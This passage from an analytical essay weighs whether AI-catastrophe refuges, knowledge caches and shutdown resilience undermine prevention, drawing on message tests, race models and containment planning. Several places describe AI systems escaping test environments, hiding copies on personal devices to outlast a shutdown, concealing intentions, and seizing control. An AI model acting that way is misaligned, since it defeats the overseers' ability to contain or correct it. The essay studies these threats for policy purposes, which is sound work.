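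The minister who oversees both departments is more like the person in the laboratory, because she approves both plans and decides how much political effort to put into each. The AI safety community is also small enough that one donor or researcher can work on both prevention and recovery.

The stakes also differ, because a student who thinks of another source of free food can replace almost all of a lost energy bar, while a refuge for a hundred strangers would replace hardly anything a minister stands to lose. Shin and Milkman expect an unattractive backup plan to do less harm, but they think the effect could be larger for goals that take years of effort, which they did not test.

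In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Research shows backup plans may keep you from achieving your goal*, Shin advises people to do everything they can towards their main goal before making a backup plan. This works for someone applying for jobs, but a society cannot start building a refuge after it has lost control of AI.

### Fatalism about the climate

Climate researchers have looked more directly at people who think effort is useless. In *How Hope and Doubt Affect Climate Change Mobilization* (2019), Jennifer Marlon and colleagues separated two kinds of doubt in surveys of Americans. Some people doubted that humanity would do enough about climate change, and others thought it could do nothing because the problem was beyond human control. The first kind of doubt was associated with more support for climate policy and more willingness to take political action, and the second with less of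 both.

This is the distinction in the table at the start of this section, but the surveys cannot show whether fatalism came before opposition to carbon taxes. Someone who dislikes the taxes for other reasons may find it convenient to say that nothing can be done.

Experiments suggest that good news can weaken effort as well. Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding (2016), in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, gave people optimistic or pessimistic news about progress on carbon emissions. The optimistic news left people less motivated to cut emissions, because it made the risk seem smaller. Critics who want experts to hide their pessimism should consider that confidence can make people complacent too.

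Frightening people has mixed effects, however. In a study published in 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tested eleven kinds of climate message on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. Messages meant to provoke negative emotions were the best at getting people to share climate information on social media, but they reduced the number of trees that people earned for a planting charity by doing a tedious task. People may therefore respond to gloomy messages with easy actions while putting less work into the harder ones that prevention depends on.

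Making the future vivid does not reliably help either. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,654 American parents to read either a factual climate report or an AI-generated letter from the future, written in one version as if by their own child. The letters increased the parents' concern for future generations but had no detectable effect on their support for climate policy or their donations.

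### Messages about AI and extinction

Campaigners who want public pressure for AI rules have tested which dangers to talk about. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages drawn at random from a list of 18. From each set, people picked the messages most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best overall, and those about human extinction did worst.

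One of their explanations, which is close to Witte's fourth step, is that reminders of death make people anxious, so people avoid or reject the message. But their test did not measure anxiety, avoidance or whether people thought action would work. Their other explanations, that people underestimate exponential growth and engage poorly with dangers they have never experienced, fit the result equally well. The test also did not include people who saw no message, so extinction could have come last out of six themes and still made people more willing to act than they were before.

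A randomised trial by the Social Change Lab in March 2026 found a similar ranking in Britain. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an online post by a technology founder, 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI. Environmental harm scored 100 on an index of willingness to act, job losses 58 and extinction 14. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. The founder thinks the prospect of extinction makes people feel powerless because there is nobody left to save, which would be a form of fatalism, but gives no measurement of powerlessness. People might simply find extinction less believable than a higher electricity bill. In YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026), only 22 per cent of Americans agreed that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more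 capable than any human.

The same post describes experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe without reducing their concern about more immediate harms.

A small study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard discussion of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. The share who agreed that reducing this risk should be a global priority also rose, from 93 to 96 per cent. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimates and none lowered them.

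This does not rule out that gloom discourages people. The respondents had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and agreeing that something is a priority takes no effort. They also estimated the risk if AI development continued unimpeded, so those who raised their estimates were saying that prevention is more necessary, not that it will fail.

More recent message tests suggest combining the danger with a remedy. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious asked conservative and liberal Americans to rate messages about AI risk as they heard them. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that both sides responded well to an argument for safety rules that began with present harms, such as lost jobs, moved on to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with catastrophe. The order may matter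 less than the mention of something a government could do. These were focus groups, and nobody heard a version without the rules.

### Believing that advanced AI is inevitable

Expecting failure does not seem to make people give up on regulating AI. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a poll of 2,000 American adults that Bryson Gillette conducted for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Some 67 per cent expected developers to build superhuman AI, and 23 per cent expected something to prevent it. Yet nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could show that the technology was safe. Even if these groups overlapped as little as possible, roughly 40 per cent of respondents both expected superhuman AI and wanted heavy regulation.

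People who knew most about what AI can already do were the most likely to expect superhuman AI (77 per cent, against 54 per cent of those who knew least), and they also called more strongly for regulation. Knowledge may explain both views, so this does not show that expecting superhuman AI makes people want regulation. But it is evidence against the idea that most people who expect superhuman AI have given up on controlling it.

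Fear and support for rules are also linked in other surveys. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), 83 per cent of Americans with very negative views of AI said that the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 43 per cent of those with very positive views. But someone who has lost hope may still tell a pollster that they support stricter rules. A better test would be whether people who expect failure still volunteer, donate or vote on the issue.

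Believing that no one in power will act may not lead to inaction either. *UK AI Compass*, a British survey, found that worry about AI was especially common among voters who had left the governing Labour Party. Of these voters, those who no longer trusted anyone in power to act tended to move to Reform, a right-wing populist party, while those who still had some trust tended to move to the Greens. Both groups still intended to vote, though AI was only one of their concerns.

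A company that thinks advanced AI is inevitable can try to build it first, an option that a voter with the same belief doesn't have. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has justified its work partly by arguing that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier. A company that accepts this argument has a reason to keep building. Discouraging news might therefore lead executives to work harder on AI and give up only on collective restraint.

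### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested how people respond to news of a shelter or recovery plan for an AI catastrophe. The closest are experiments on how people respond to solar geoengineering, but that is meant to help everybody, and its advocates do not generally present it as something to use after civilisation has collapsed.

Researchers could test the public's reaction without much difficulty by randomly assigning people to read about AI risk alone, AI risk and a refuge, or both plus a specific safety law they could support. They could then ask participants how serious the danger is, whether prevention can work and whether their own actions matter, and offer them a real petition to sign. If fatalism is the problem, reading about the refuge should lower people's belief that prevention can work, and reading about the law should restore it.

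The number of participants a trial needs depends on the smallest effect that matters. In the Social Change Lab trial, more than a quarter of the people signed a petition. Detecting a fall in signing from 25 to 20 per cent, with the usual 80 per cent chance of success, would take about 1,100 people in each group. Detecting a fall to 24 per cent would take nearly 30,000. No sample of that size exists for the executives and officials whose discouragement would matter most, so researchers would have to interview them or study what they did after a real announcement.

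## Refuges and knowledge caches for a loss of control to AI

Until someone runs such an experiment, the case about AI has to rely on reasoning about the mechanisms. The worry that refuges would reassure people, and so weaken prevention, depends first on whether a refuge could protect anyone.

### Whether anyone would survive

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who campaign for a halt to the development of superintelligence, titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which implies that refuges would not save anyone. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, sounded almost as pessimistic about shelters. When an interviewer at a Wall Street Journal conference in October 2023 asked whether he had a bunker, he said that he had "structures", but that none of it would help if AGI went wrong.

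For anyone who agrees, the protected share is zero, so a refuge does not change any rational calculation. They could still object that it wastes money, discourages people, or reassures those who wrongly expect it to work.

Others doubt that everyone would die. Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work and so has a commercial interest in faster AI progress, says in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book relies on parables and "vague theoretical arguments". Svarc (2025) argues in *Defending Alignment* that philosophers who predict destructive conflict between humanity and extremely powerful AI have not substantiated the claim. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also treats extinction as a claim that needs its own argument. People live all over the world in very different circumstances, so anyone predicting extinction must explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would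 all fail.

These doubts support the case for a refuge less than they seem to. An AI that ignored people, or did its damage through power cuts and broken supply chains, would leave many survivors outside the refuge too. Humanity's survival depends on a refuge only if the catastrophe kills everyone outside and spares the people inside. An engineered pandemic might do this, if the AI behind it did not then search for survivors.

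Suppose a donor who cares only about avoiding extinction considers 100 possible catastrophes. She thinks 70 would kill everyone, 25 would leave survivors in many places, and 5 would kill everyone except the people in a refuge. The refuge would then prevent 5 of 75 extinctions, or about 7 per cent. Under the earlier worked model, she would accept a rise in the probability of catastrophe from 10 to 10.7 per cent in exchange for the refuge. If she instead thought that 60 would kill everyone and 15 would spare only the people in the refuge, it would prevent 20 per cent of extinctions and she would accept a rise to 12.5 per cent. Nobody has good evidence for any of these numbers, so two reasonable donors could respond very differently to the same refuge.

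*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes three ways humanity could lose its future: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and permanent disempowerment, in which people live on, perhaps comfortably, but have lost all real influence over where civilisation is heading. Refuges are meant to prevent extinction, and knowledge caches are meant to help people rebuild after a collapse, which works only if enough of them survive to read the material. Neither does much about disempowerment, which could come gradually as people hand over decisions, without any disaster to shelter from. A printed manual might teach people to run a power station without AI, but they would still need the authority to do it.

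*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also explains why recovery prospects can be a misleading measure of progress. Suppose a catastrophe is 10 per cent likely, and humanity would recover in half the cases. New safety rules then prevent most of the recoverable catastrophes and a few of the others, leaving a 1 per cent chance of a recoverable catastrophe and a 4 per cent chance of an unrecoverable one. The chance of recovering from a catastrophe has fallen from 50 to 20 per cent, even though the chance of permanent loss has also fallen, from 5 to 4 per cent. Someone who saw only the chance of recovery would think the situation had become worse when it had become safer.

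### Who would have a place

One critic argues in an online discussion that refuge projects separate the interests of the global elite from everyone else's survival. If rich people can buy a way out, the critic says, there is less collective incentive to prevent engineered pandemics or an AI catastrophe. The critic thinks the money should go to safety measures that protect everybody.

This objection applies to AI more than to many other dangers, because a small number of executives, investors and officials make the important decisions and many of them could afford a shelter. Suppose an executive expects a catastrophe to kill everyone outside a shelter, and thinks her private bunker has a one in five chance of saving her. By the worked model, if she considers only her own survival, she accepts a 12.5 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 10 per cent, which adds 200 million expected deaths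 among the 8 billion people without a bunker. If she responds as weakly as Denkenberger and colleagues estimated governments did to nuclear winter, the increase is nearly 2 million. There is no good evidence about executives to show which estimate is closer.

The critic's argument applies much less to a refuge for a hundred strangers that would not have a place for a minister, a chief executive or an AI engineer. If the foundation chose the residents by lottery, even its own staff would have almost nothing to gain personally. The argument still applies to donors who mainly value future generations.

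A refuge can also reassure people without protecting them. A developer might cite a successful two-year trial of a refuge's air, water and food, but this would not show that the refuge could protect people from a hostile AI, because the trial could not include one.

Publicity also makes a refuge less likely to work against a hostile AI, which would find the best-known refuge first. An AI system with internet access could read the foundation's press release, including the location of the shelter. Some people involved in refuge planning have suggested building several and keeping a few very secret, though others pointed out that it is easier to cooperate with local people if they know about the refuge.

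Knowledge caches raise fewer of these concerns. A vault of manuals and seeds would not protect anyone during the catastrophe, so it gives an executive no personal reason to be less careful. It also reveals little about what its builders expect from AI, because it would be useful after a nuclear war or a pandemic too. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which opened in Norway in 2008, is nicknamed the "doomsday vault". Its first withdrawal, in 2015, replaced seeds that scientists could no longer reach because of the war in Syria. A vault that contained only AI safety research would be a clearer sign of what its builders feared. It could also help survivors build dangerous AI again if it preserved the methods along with the warnings.

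### Developers who are already racing

Some developers may already take no account of the danger they share with their rivals, in which case a refuge cannot make them take less. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a formal version of this idea. Two rivals, such as the United States and China, can each deploy AGI at any time. The first to do so pays an investment cost I. With probability π the system is safe, and its owner wins a prize worth V. Otherwise there is a catastrophe, which costs each rival D, whoever caused it. If second place is worth nothing, the expected payoffs are:

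Deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Coming second: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other, leaving πV − I. Each rival therefore wants to deploy first whenever the prize V is greater than I/π, even if the catastrophe would be ten times as bad.

Suppose the investment is 10 billion dollars, the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each rival 200 billion. Each rival wants to deploy first once the prize reaches 12.5 billion. A developer with no competitor would deploy only if the prize reached 62.5 billion, because it would weigh its own expected loss of 40 billion. Tan calls the range between these two figures the "suicide region", where developers deploy although they expect to lose by doing so. A planner who counted both rivals' losses would deploy only if the prize reached 112.5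 billion.

A refuge that halved both rivals' losses, far more than any real refuge could do, would replace D with D/2 in both lines, and the term would still disappear. Tan assumes that the catastrophe harms both rivals equally and leaves unequal losses to later research. But a private bunker does not change the result either, because each developer compares its own two payoffs, and the bunker raises both by the same amount as long as it works no matter who caused the catastrophe.

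The race model also shows how AI refuges differ from fallout shelters. In a nuclear standoff, a country that holds its fire survives, so the losses from war count only against attacking. With the same invented numbers, a first strike becomes worthwhile at 62.5 billion, and shelters that halve the loss lower this to 37.5 billion. Critics of civil defence described this danger. In Tan's race, waiting does not keep a country safe, so there is no deterrent for a shelter to weaken.

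The shared loss still affects deployment in other situations. The table, adapted from Tan's equations, shows the smallest prize for which a developer would deploy, with and without a shelter that halves the developer's loss.

| Situation | No shelter | With a shelter |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals are equally careful and equally advanced | 12.5 billion | 12.5 billion |
| The developer knows its rival is years behind | 62.5 billion | 37.5 billion |
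| The developer thinks its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's 77% | 5 billion | 8.75 billion |
| Only the developer that deploys can reach its shelter in time | 12.5 billion | Any prize at all |

A developer whose rival is years behind has room to be careful, and a shelter makes it less careful. This complicates efforts to slow the race by letting rivals inspect each other's progress, because the inspections create the conditions in which a shelter does harm.

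In the third case, the shelter makes the developer more patient. A company that considers itself the safest has an extra reason to hurry, which is to stop a less careful rival from causing a catastrophe. The shelter weakens that reason because the company has less to fear from the rival's mistakes. Risk salience has the opposite effect. If news of a refuge convinced the company that a catastrophe would cost 400 billion instead of 200 billion, it would deploy for any prize at all. The same reaction that makes voters demand more prevention could therefore make a racing developer less patient.

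The last row may be the most worrying, because someone about to switch on a dangerous system knows when to be near the bunker, while a rival might get no warning. Even a shelter that removed a tenth of the deployer's loss would lower the threshold from 12.5 to 7.5 billion. Tan proposes requiring developers to put up money that they would forfeit if they deployed without an independent safety certificate. In this example, the first 20 billion of any such liability would only cancel the shelter's effect.

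The cancellation also applies only to the decision about when to deploy. In Tan's model, safety depends entirely on how long the developer waits, but real developers can take some precautions without losing much time. Suppose the prize is 20 billion, the loss from an unsafe system is 200 billion, and an extra test would raise the chance of a safe system by one percentage point. The test is worth 2.2 billion to the developer, because it makes the prize more likely and the loss less likely. With a shelter that halves the loss, the test is worth 1.2 billion. A racing developer may therefore still care about the shared danger when deciding whether to run the test, and a shelter can weaken that concern.

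Developers and governments may also be able to agree on restraint before the race begins. Tan describes an earlier model by Lisa Abraham and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation, in which both sides can stick to safe development if a catastrophe would cost more than being first is worth. If being first were worth 100 billion and the catastrophe would cost 120 billion, a shelter that removed more than a sixth of the loss could undo the agreement.

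It is uncertain how closely real developers resemble the ones in the model. Tan argues that companies are already giving up safety for speed, citing OpenAI's 2024 decision to disband its "Superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. That fits the model, but a company might also close a team because of costs, disagreements or resignations. The conclusion also depends on assuming that second place is worth almost nothing. If the winner had to share half the prize, nobody would gain by going first.

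### Leaving others behind, or forbidding anyone to leave

Even if a refuge did not change anyone's behaviour, people might think it wrong to build one while others have no protection. An exploratory essay on the ethics of existential risk describes two opposite errors. "Existential desertion" means escaping a danger and leaving others to face it, while "existential conscription" means refusing to let anyone escape, so that everybody has to work on the common solution.

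According to the essay, desertion is hardest to justify when the escape route is too expensive for most people, uses resources that the common effort needs, or damages trust in that effort. It is also worse if the people escaping caused the danger or could have reduced it. All of these objections might apply to an AI executive with a private bunker. The case against escaping is weaker if it uses few resources, if the people escaping did little to create the danger, if they draw lots for places, or if the world has ignored repeated warnings. The foundation's refuge, which chooses its residents by lottery, would do fairly well by these criteria.

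In Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest*, the world's governments impose a kind of conscription by treating plans to escape an alien invasion as a crime. A milder form appears in complaints that settling Mars would mean abandoning the Earth. According to the essay, conscription is hardest to defend when there is no serious common effort to join, or when that effort does not need the people who want to leave. It makes more sense if a solution is possible but a single defector could ruin it.

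One careless laboratory might be able to cause a loss of control, so this last condition could apply to AI. But it supports restricting only the few people who could ruin the common effort, not a retired teacher who builds a cellar shelter. A rule could bar the senior staff of AI companies from owning private refuges. It would be very hard to enforce, because a hidden bunker looks like any other building project, and it would intrude greatly on private life for an uncertain gain. Requiring them to disclose their shelters would be less intrusive. The public would also learn more about what insiders fear, which might be useful or might spread the fatalism that critics worry about.

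The essay argues that both errors are less relevant to AI than to nuclear war or engineered pandemics, because survival after an AI catastrophe seems likely to be all or nothing. If that is right, people who desert to a bunker are no safer there, and banning them from fleeing protects nobody.

### Precautions that might make failure worse

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne go further and ask whether safety measures in general could make an AI catastrophe worse. They give the example of a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher, so she would fall further, and the kind thing to do is refuse. Their argument about AI has four premises.

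1. An AI system will eventually fail badly, in a way that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the outcome is likely to be.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure, so AI is likely to be more powerful when it comes.
4. People should not do things that they expect to make the outcome worse.

Together these premises imply that people should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle in which the reader has to decide which premise is false.

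Someone could reject the second premise by arguing that preparedness could limit the damage. But it might not work against a final catastrophe. Fallible people would have to design and operate the defences, and undoing damage takes more precision than causing it. Even defences that are normally adequate would have moments of weakness, which would matter more as AI grew stronger.

In their view, attempts to limit damage could even do harm if they change when failures happen. Suppose the damage from a failure is the square of the number of years until it happens. A failure in year 6 would cause 36 units of damage. If the defences made the failure equally likely to come in year 2 or year 10, the average date would still be year 6, but the expected damage would rise to 52 units.

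This argument depends on damage growing without limit. If damage could not exceed 40 units, because everyone would be dead, the spread-out failure would cause 22 units on average, and the defences would help. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that if there is a maximum, the argument works only up to the point where a failure would kill everyone. They are not sure there is a maximum, since an AI could also torture people indefinitely.

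They have no objection to ordinary measures, such as antiviral drugs for a patient whom an AI system is about to infect, unless these encourage people to develop more powerful AI faster. They also accept that handles on the cliff might be a good idea, because they would make the climb safer and slow a fall. Unlike the handles, a refuge only saves some people at the bottom and does nothing to slow the fall.

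The climbing argument implies that the reassurance a refuge gives developers could do some good. If it makes them careless, their systems should fail sooner, while the systems are weaker, which is preferable under the climbing argument. But if it makes them bolder, so that they build more powerful systems before the first failure, it would do harm. Critics of refuges usually do not say which of these effects they fear.

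In an online discussion of *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, one reader objected that the argument overlooks the main safety measure many campaigners want, which is to pause or stop AI development. Unlike chalk, which helps a climber go higher, a pause would bring her down. The objection is good because it shows that the third premise is false for at least some safety measures. The first premise may also be false, since a climber standing on the ground cannot fall.

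*AI Survival Stories*, a companion article by Cappelen, Hawthorne and Simon Goldstein, argues that preventing small accidents removes warnings that might persuade the public to support a ban on dangerous AI research. The article suggests that it may be better to let some accidents happen and use them to campaign for a ban. The same reasoning would count against preparedness. If a hospital can switch to paper records when its AI system fails, its patients are protected, but the public has one less reason to worry about AI.

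In *Automation and its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) reply to the companion article. They accept that current safety work might increase the risk and that a ban may be necessary, but they object to letting accidents happen in order to get one. They doubt it is permissible to allow serious harm to others for the sake of a ban that might never come or might not be needed. Accidents are also an unreliable way to get a ban, because companies can describe a small one as a glitch they have fixed, and a very large one may come too late. The most dangerous systems might give no warning at all, behaving well until they were too powerful to stop.

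Tan's model gives a further reason for doubt. In the model, an accident does not change when rivals deploy if it only convinces them that a catastrophe would be worse than they thought. To change that timing, it would have to alarm governments enough that they impose liability or make the winner share the prize.

Sterri and Skjelbred would rather use anger about jobs lost to AI, which they expect to reach more people and to be harder to dismiss. Their plan involves letting automation go ahead quickly, or even speeding it up, and they admit that mass unemployment might bring authoritarian governments to power or make wars more likely. They also point out that people who did nothing to prevent AI accidents would have little credibility when campaigning against them. Refuge builders would have the same problem if they asked governments to prevent a catastrophe while spending all their own money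 on surviving it.

The companion article drew several published responses, including Svarc's. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied by returning to their reasons for doubting that people can align powerful AI, including that such systems will form goals that conflict with human ones. Much of the dispute over the climbing argument is about whether these doubts are justified. If there is a reasonable chance that people can make AI safe, the climber is not certain to fall, and the chalk may help her reach the top.

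### Recovery planning by late 2026

Most published planning for a loss of control, including Gruetzemacher's work on incident management, covers the first hours and days, when people might still contain the system. Governments have mainly worked on reporting and response. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for adding AI to existing plans for responding to cyberattacks. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious safety incidents, including a loss of control that kills or injures someone, to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the response to earthquakes and wildfires. These reports may give emergency planners their first detailed information about what such accidents look like, but they are not plans for rebuilding afterward.

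*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, dated October 2026, covers recovery more fully. It recommends independent backups, alternative communications and procedures for running essential services when AI systems are unavailable or unsafe. It also warns that recovery arrangements may depend on the infrastructure they are meant to replace. For example, people whose networks were down could not reach an archive stored with a cloud provider. Prevention and recovery may also need the same resources. Drills and small incidents can test only parts of a plan for a global disaster.

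The people who planned a refuge project in 2022 did not promise protection from hostile AI, so a developer could not reasonably cite their work as a reason to relax. But public statements are a poor guide to whether anyone has relaxed. A chief executive who ran fewer tests because he owned a bunker would have good reason to hide it, and might not even be aware of the connection. Discouragement is easier to express in public, and journalists have already interpreted technology billionaires' bunkers as a sign that the people building AI are afraid of it.

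The best-known example from inside a laboratory, Ilya Sutskever's 2023 remark about a bunker, is ambiguous. That same year he became one of the two leaders of the Superalignment team, the group that Tan cites. Talking about a shelter did not stop him from working on prevention, though nobody can tell whether he would have worked harder without it. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after he and the other leader, Jan Leike, had resigned. Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken second place to "shiny products" and did not mention bunkers.

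## Preparation that makes prevention easier

Some preparation could make prevention easier, although critics of refuges assume that the two compete. Stopping a runaway AI system may require switching off networks or power stations that everybody depends on, and leaders may do that sooner if they expect people to cope without them.

### Gruetzemacher's two forms of resilience

Gruetzemacher ranks the ways of containing an AI system by how much else they disrupt. The mildest affect at most one data centre. Stronger measures cut off whole regions of cloud computing, parts of the internet or fleets of robots. The most drastic shut down power and industrial production, which he expects would harm billions of people by interrupting their medical care, food and water.

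He then describes two forms of resilience. One, "resilience to impossible scenarios," keeps a loss of control from becoming permanent. For example, robots could stop working unless a computer under human control regularly renewed a permission built into their hardware. Power stations could have physical off switches that no cyberattack can bypass, and restarting a station could require two people on site. These are preventive measures because they lower the chance of the worst outcome.

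"Resilience to containment measures" reduces the harm people would do to themselves by switching things off. Gruetzemacher's priorities are food, medicines and power, and he notes that cold countries could be badly exposed if they lost natural gas in winter. He says no government has acted on research into feeding people after a global catastrophe, and he doubts that existing emergency plans would work across a whole country.

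He argues that leaders are more likely to order a necessary shutdown if they know the harm it causes will be manageable. If so, stockpiling grain lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe without directly affecting any AI system.

### When a shutdown is worth its cost

Weather forecasters use a rule for decisions like this one. *Predictability and economic value* traces the rule back to 1922. If precautions cost C and a disaster without them costs L, precautions are worth taking when the probability of the disaster is greater than C/L.

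Suppose an AI catastrophe would do 100 units of damage and a shutdown that prevents it would do 20. Leaders should order the shutdown once they think the catastrophe is more than 20 per cent likely. If stores of food and backup power cut the shutdown's damage to 5 units, that threshold falls to 5 per cent. The table adds two complications.

| Situation | Cost of the shutdown | Damage from the catastrophe | Chance that the shutdown works | Leaders act above |
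|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stores | 20 | 100 | 100% | 20% |
| Stores | 5 | 100 | 100% | 5% |
| No stores, unreliable shutdown | 20 | 100 | 50% | 40% |
| Stores, unreliable shutdown | 5 | 100 | 50% | 10% |
| Stores that also limit the catastrophe's damage | 5 | 25 | 100% | 20% |

In the last row, the stores are as useful against the catastrophe as against the shutdown, so leaders have no more reason to act than they would without stores. Stores lower the threshold only if they reduce the damage from the shutdown by a larger proportion than the damage from the catastrophe. This is probably true if the AI system could kill everyone, because stores would then do little against the catastrophe. It might not be true if the danger were a broken supply chain, since stores would help with that too.

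A lower threshold saves time. If the evidence doubles the probability of catastrophe each day, leaders who act at 5 per cent will act two days before those who wait for 20 per cent. Gruetzemacher describes a short period in which a capable system has escaped but still depends on computers that people can identify. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that shutting down AI is fairly easy while it is confined to data centres and much harder once it has spread to personal computers. Waiting therefore also increases the harm a shutdown would cause. If that harm rose from 20 to 40 during those two days, leaders who had waited for 20 per cent would have reason to wait for 40 per cent.

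Stockpiles also affect how long a shutdown can last. Gruetzemacher warns that an AI system might hide copies of itself on people's devices and revive them when the news reports that restrictions are easing. People would have to remove the system before reconnecting everything. A country with only two weeks of food might have to reconnect before its engineers had finished removing the system.

The best evidence on how officials might behave is indirect. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which analysts and current or former US officials advised an imaginary president. In the scenario, a cyberattack on robots, vehicles and infrastructure killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and a week later investigators blamed uncontrolled AI agents. Participants wanted to switch off particular systems and doubted that the government could manage a wider shutdown.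 They expected emergency measures to have serious social and economic effects and wanted estimates of those effects.

Participants were clearly thinking about the harm a shutdown would cause, as Gruetzemacher's argument requires. But they also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action, even if it was disruptive. No group learned that the country had large stores of food, so the exercises cannot show whether knowing this would have made them act sooner. Repeating the exercise and telling half the groups about such stores would be a cheap way to test this.

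Gruetzemacher limits the benefit to cases where an AI system deliberately resists control. For accidents, such as trading systems that set each other off, he recommends automatic circuit breakers, which work without anyone's permission. This limit seems too strict, because somebody has to set the trigger in advance and could make it more sensitive if false triggers did less harm.

He also claims that credible shutdowns would deter AI systems from trying to seize control. *National Review* made a similar case for fallout shelters, and his claim has a similar weakness. A system that expects people to switch it off early has a reason to hide its intentions better or to act before people are ready. Gruetzemacher himself says a system that expects to be replaced soon might take significant risks.

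### More false alarms

Leaders who act on weaker evidence will order more unnecessary shutdowns. If their estimates are accurate, up to 80 per cent of shutdowns could be false alarms when they act on a 20 per cent chance that the danger is real, and up to 95 per cent when they act on a 5 per cent chance.

Shutting down can be worthwhile even when most alarms are false. If ten incidents each had a 10 per cent chance of becoming a catastrophe, leaders with stores would shut everything down ten times, for a total loss of 50, and on average nine of the shutdowns would be unnecessary. Leaders without stores would do nothing and, on average, face one catastrophe, with a loss of 100.

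This assumes that people keep cooperating. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith studied what happens to weather warnings when people stop. In their simplest model, the share of people who obey equals the probability threshold for issuing a warning, so if a service warns at 10 per cent, only one person in ten obeys. They also assume that forecasts of every probability are equally common.

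Under their formula, the best threshold in the shutdown example is 60 per cent without stores and 58 per cent with them, so the stores hardly matter. At a low threshold, nearly everyone ignores the order, so the shutdown achieves almost nothing, however little it costs. People cooperate more in other versions of the model, but the best threshold can still be high. It is about 30 per cent in one case where a precaution costs only 1 per cent of the possible loss.

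The model probably exaggerates the problem for shutdowns. In the model, users become less tolerant as false alarms become more common, however little each alarm harms them. Households with food and heating would probably forgive a mistaken shutdown more easily than households without them. A government can also order a power station to close without persuading every household, though participants in the RAND exercises thought the government would need the cooperation of the companies that build and run many of the systems at risk.

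Gruetzemacher wants extremely high confidence before anyone shuts down power on a large scale, and he accepts that leaders may not get it quickly. He also says the confidence required for a measure should be roughly proportional to the damage it does. By that rule, stores that reduced the damage from a shutdown would let leaders act with less confidence, but only after someone had shown that they worked.

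### An excuse for riskier development

A cheaper shutdown might also make governments more willing to allow risky AI systems. Suppose that without stores, each incident leads to a shutdown costing 20. Because leaders wait, the shutdown fails one time in four, and each failure costs another 100, so the average incident costs 45. With stores, the shutdown costs 5 and, because leaders act earlier, fails one time in ten, so the average incident costs 15.

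A regulator who behaved like the decision-maker in the worked model of protection would respond by tolerating three times as many incidents. Each incident would be safer, but catastrophes would become 20 per cent more common. If acting earlier cut the failure rate to one in twenty, the regulator would tolerate 4.5 times as many incidents and catastrophes would become 10 per cent less common. In this model, stores do harm when they reduce the cost of a shutdown by a larger proportion than they reduce its chance of failing.

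Real governments would probably relax much less, judging by how weakly they responded to the discovery of nuclear winter. Companies have even less reason to relax, because they would not bear most of the costs of a national shutdown anyway. But companies could still use the stores as an argument against regulation. An online post, *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, says that if defences could stop a superintelligence from doing harm, even open-source AI would no longer threaten humanity's existence. A lobbyist could easily repeat the claim about open-source AI without mentioning that it depends on such defences.

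Resilience can also be a reason to race less. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that countries will compete over the benefits of AI that remain after subtracting the damage from its accidents. A country that develops advanced AI later but copes better with the damage could overtake the one that got there first. If governments believed this, they would see some value in coming second. Tan's model of the race predicts reckless deployment largely because second place has no value. But Jackson also argues that resilience will help countries profit from AI, which could encourage governments to adopt it faster. His argument rests on hypothetical futures, so it does not show which response is more likely.

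### Who would pay for a refuge

Food stores would help people alive today, whereas refuges mostly would not. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, call refuges "pure longtermist goods", meaning goods that do little for the present generation but improve humanity's long-term prospects. They argue that prevention is worth paying for for the sake of people alive now, so it does not need a longtermist justification.

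1. They estimate that a set of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade.
2. They assume that these measures would reduce the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. They consider this cautious.
3. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the measures would save about 181,500 American lives on average.
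4. US transport officials use values for a life saved that start at about $7 million, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion.
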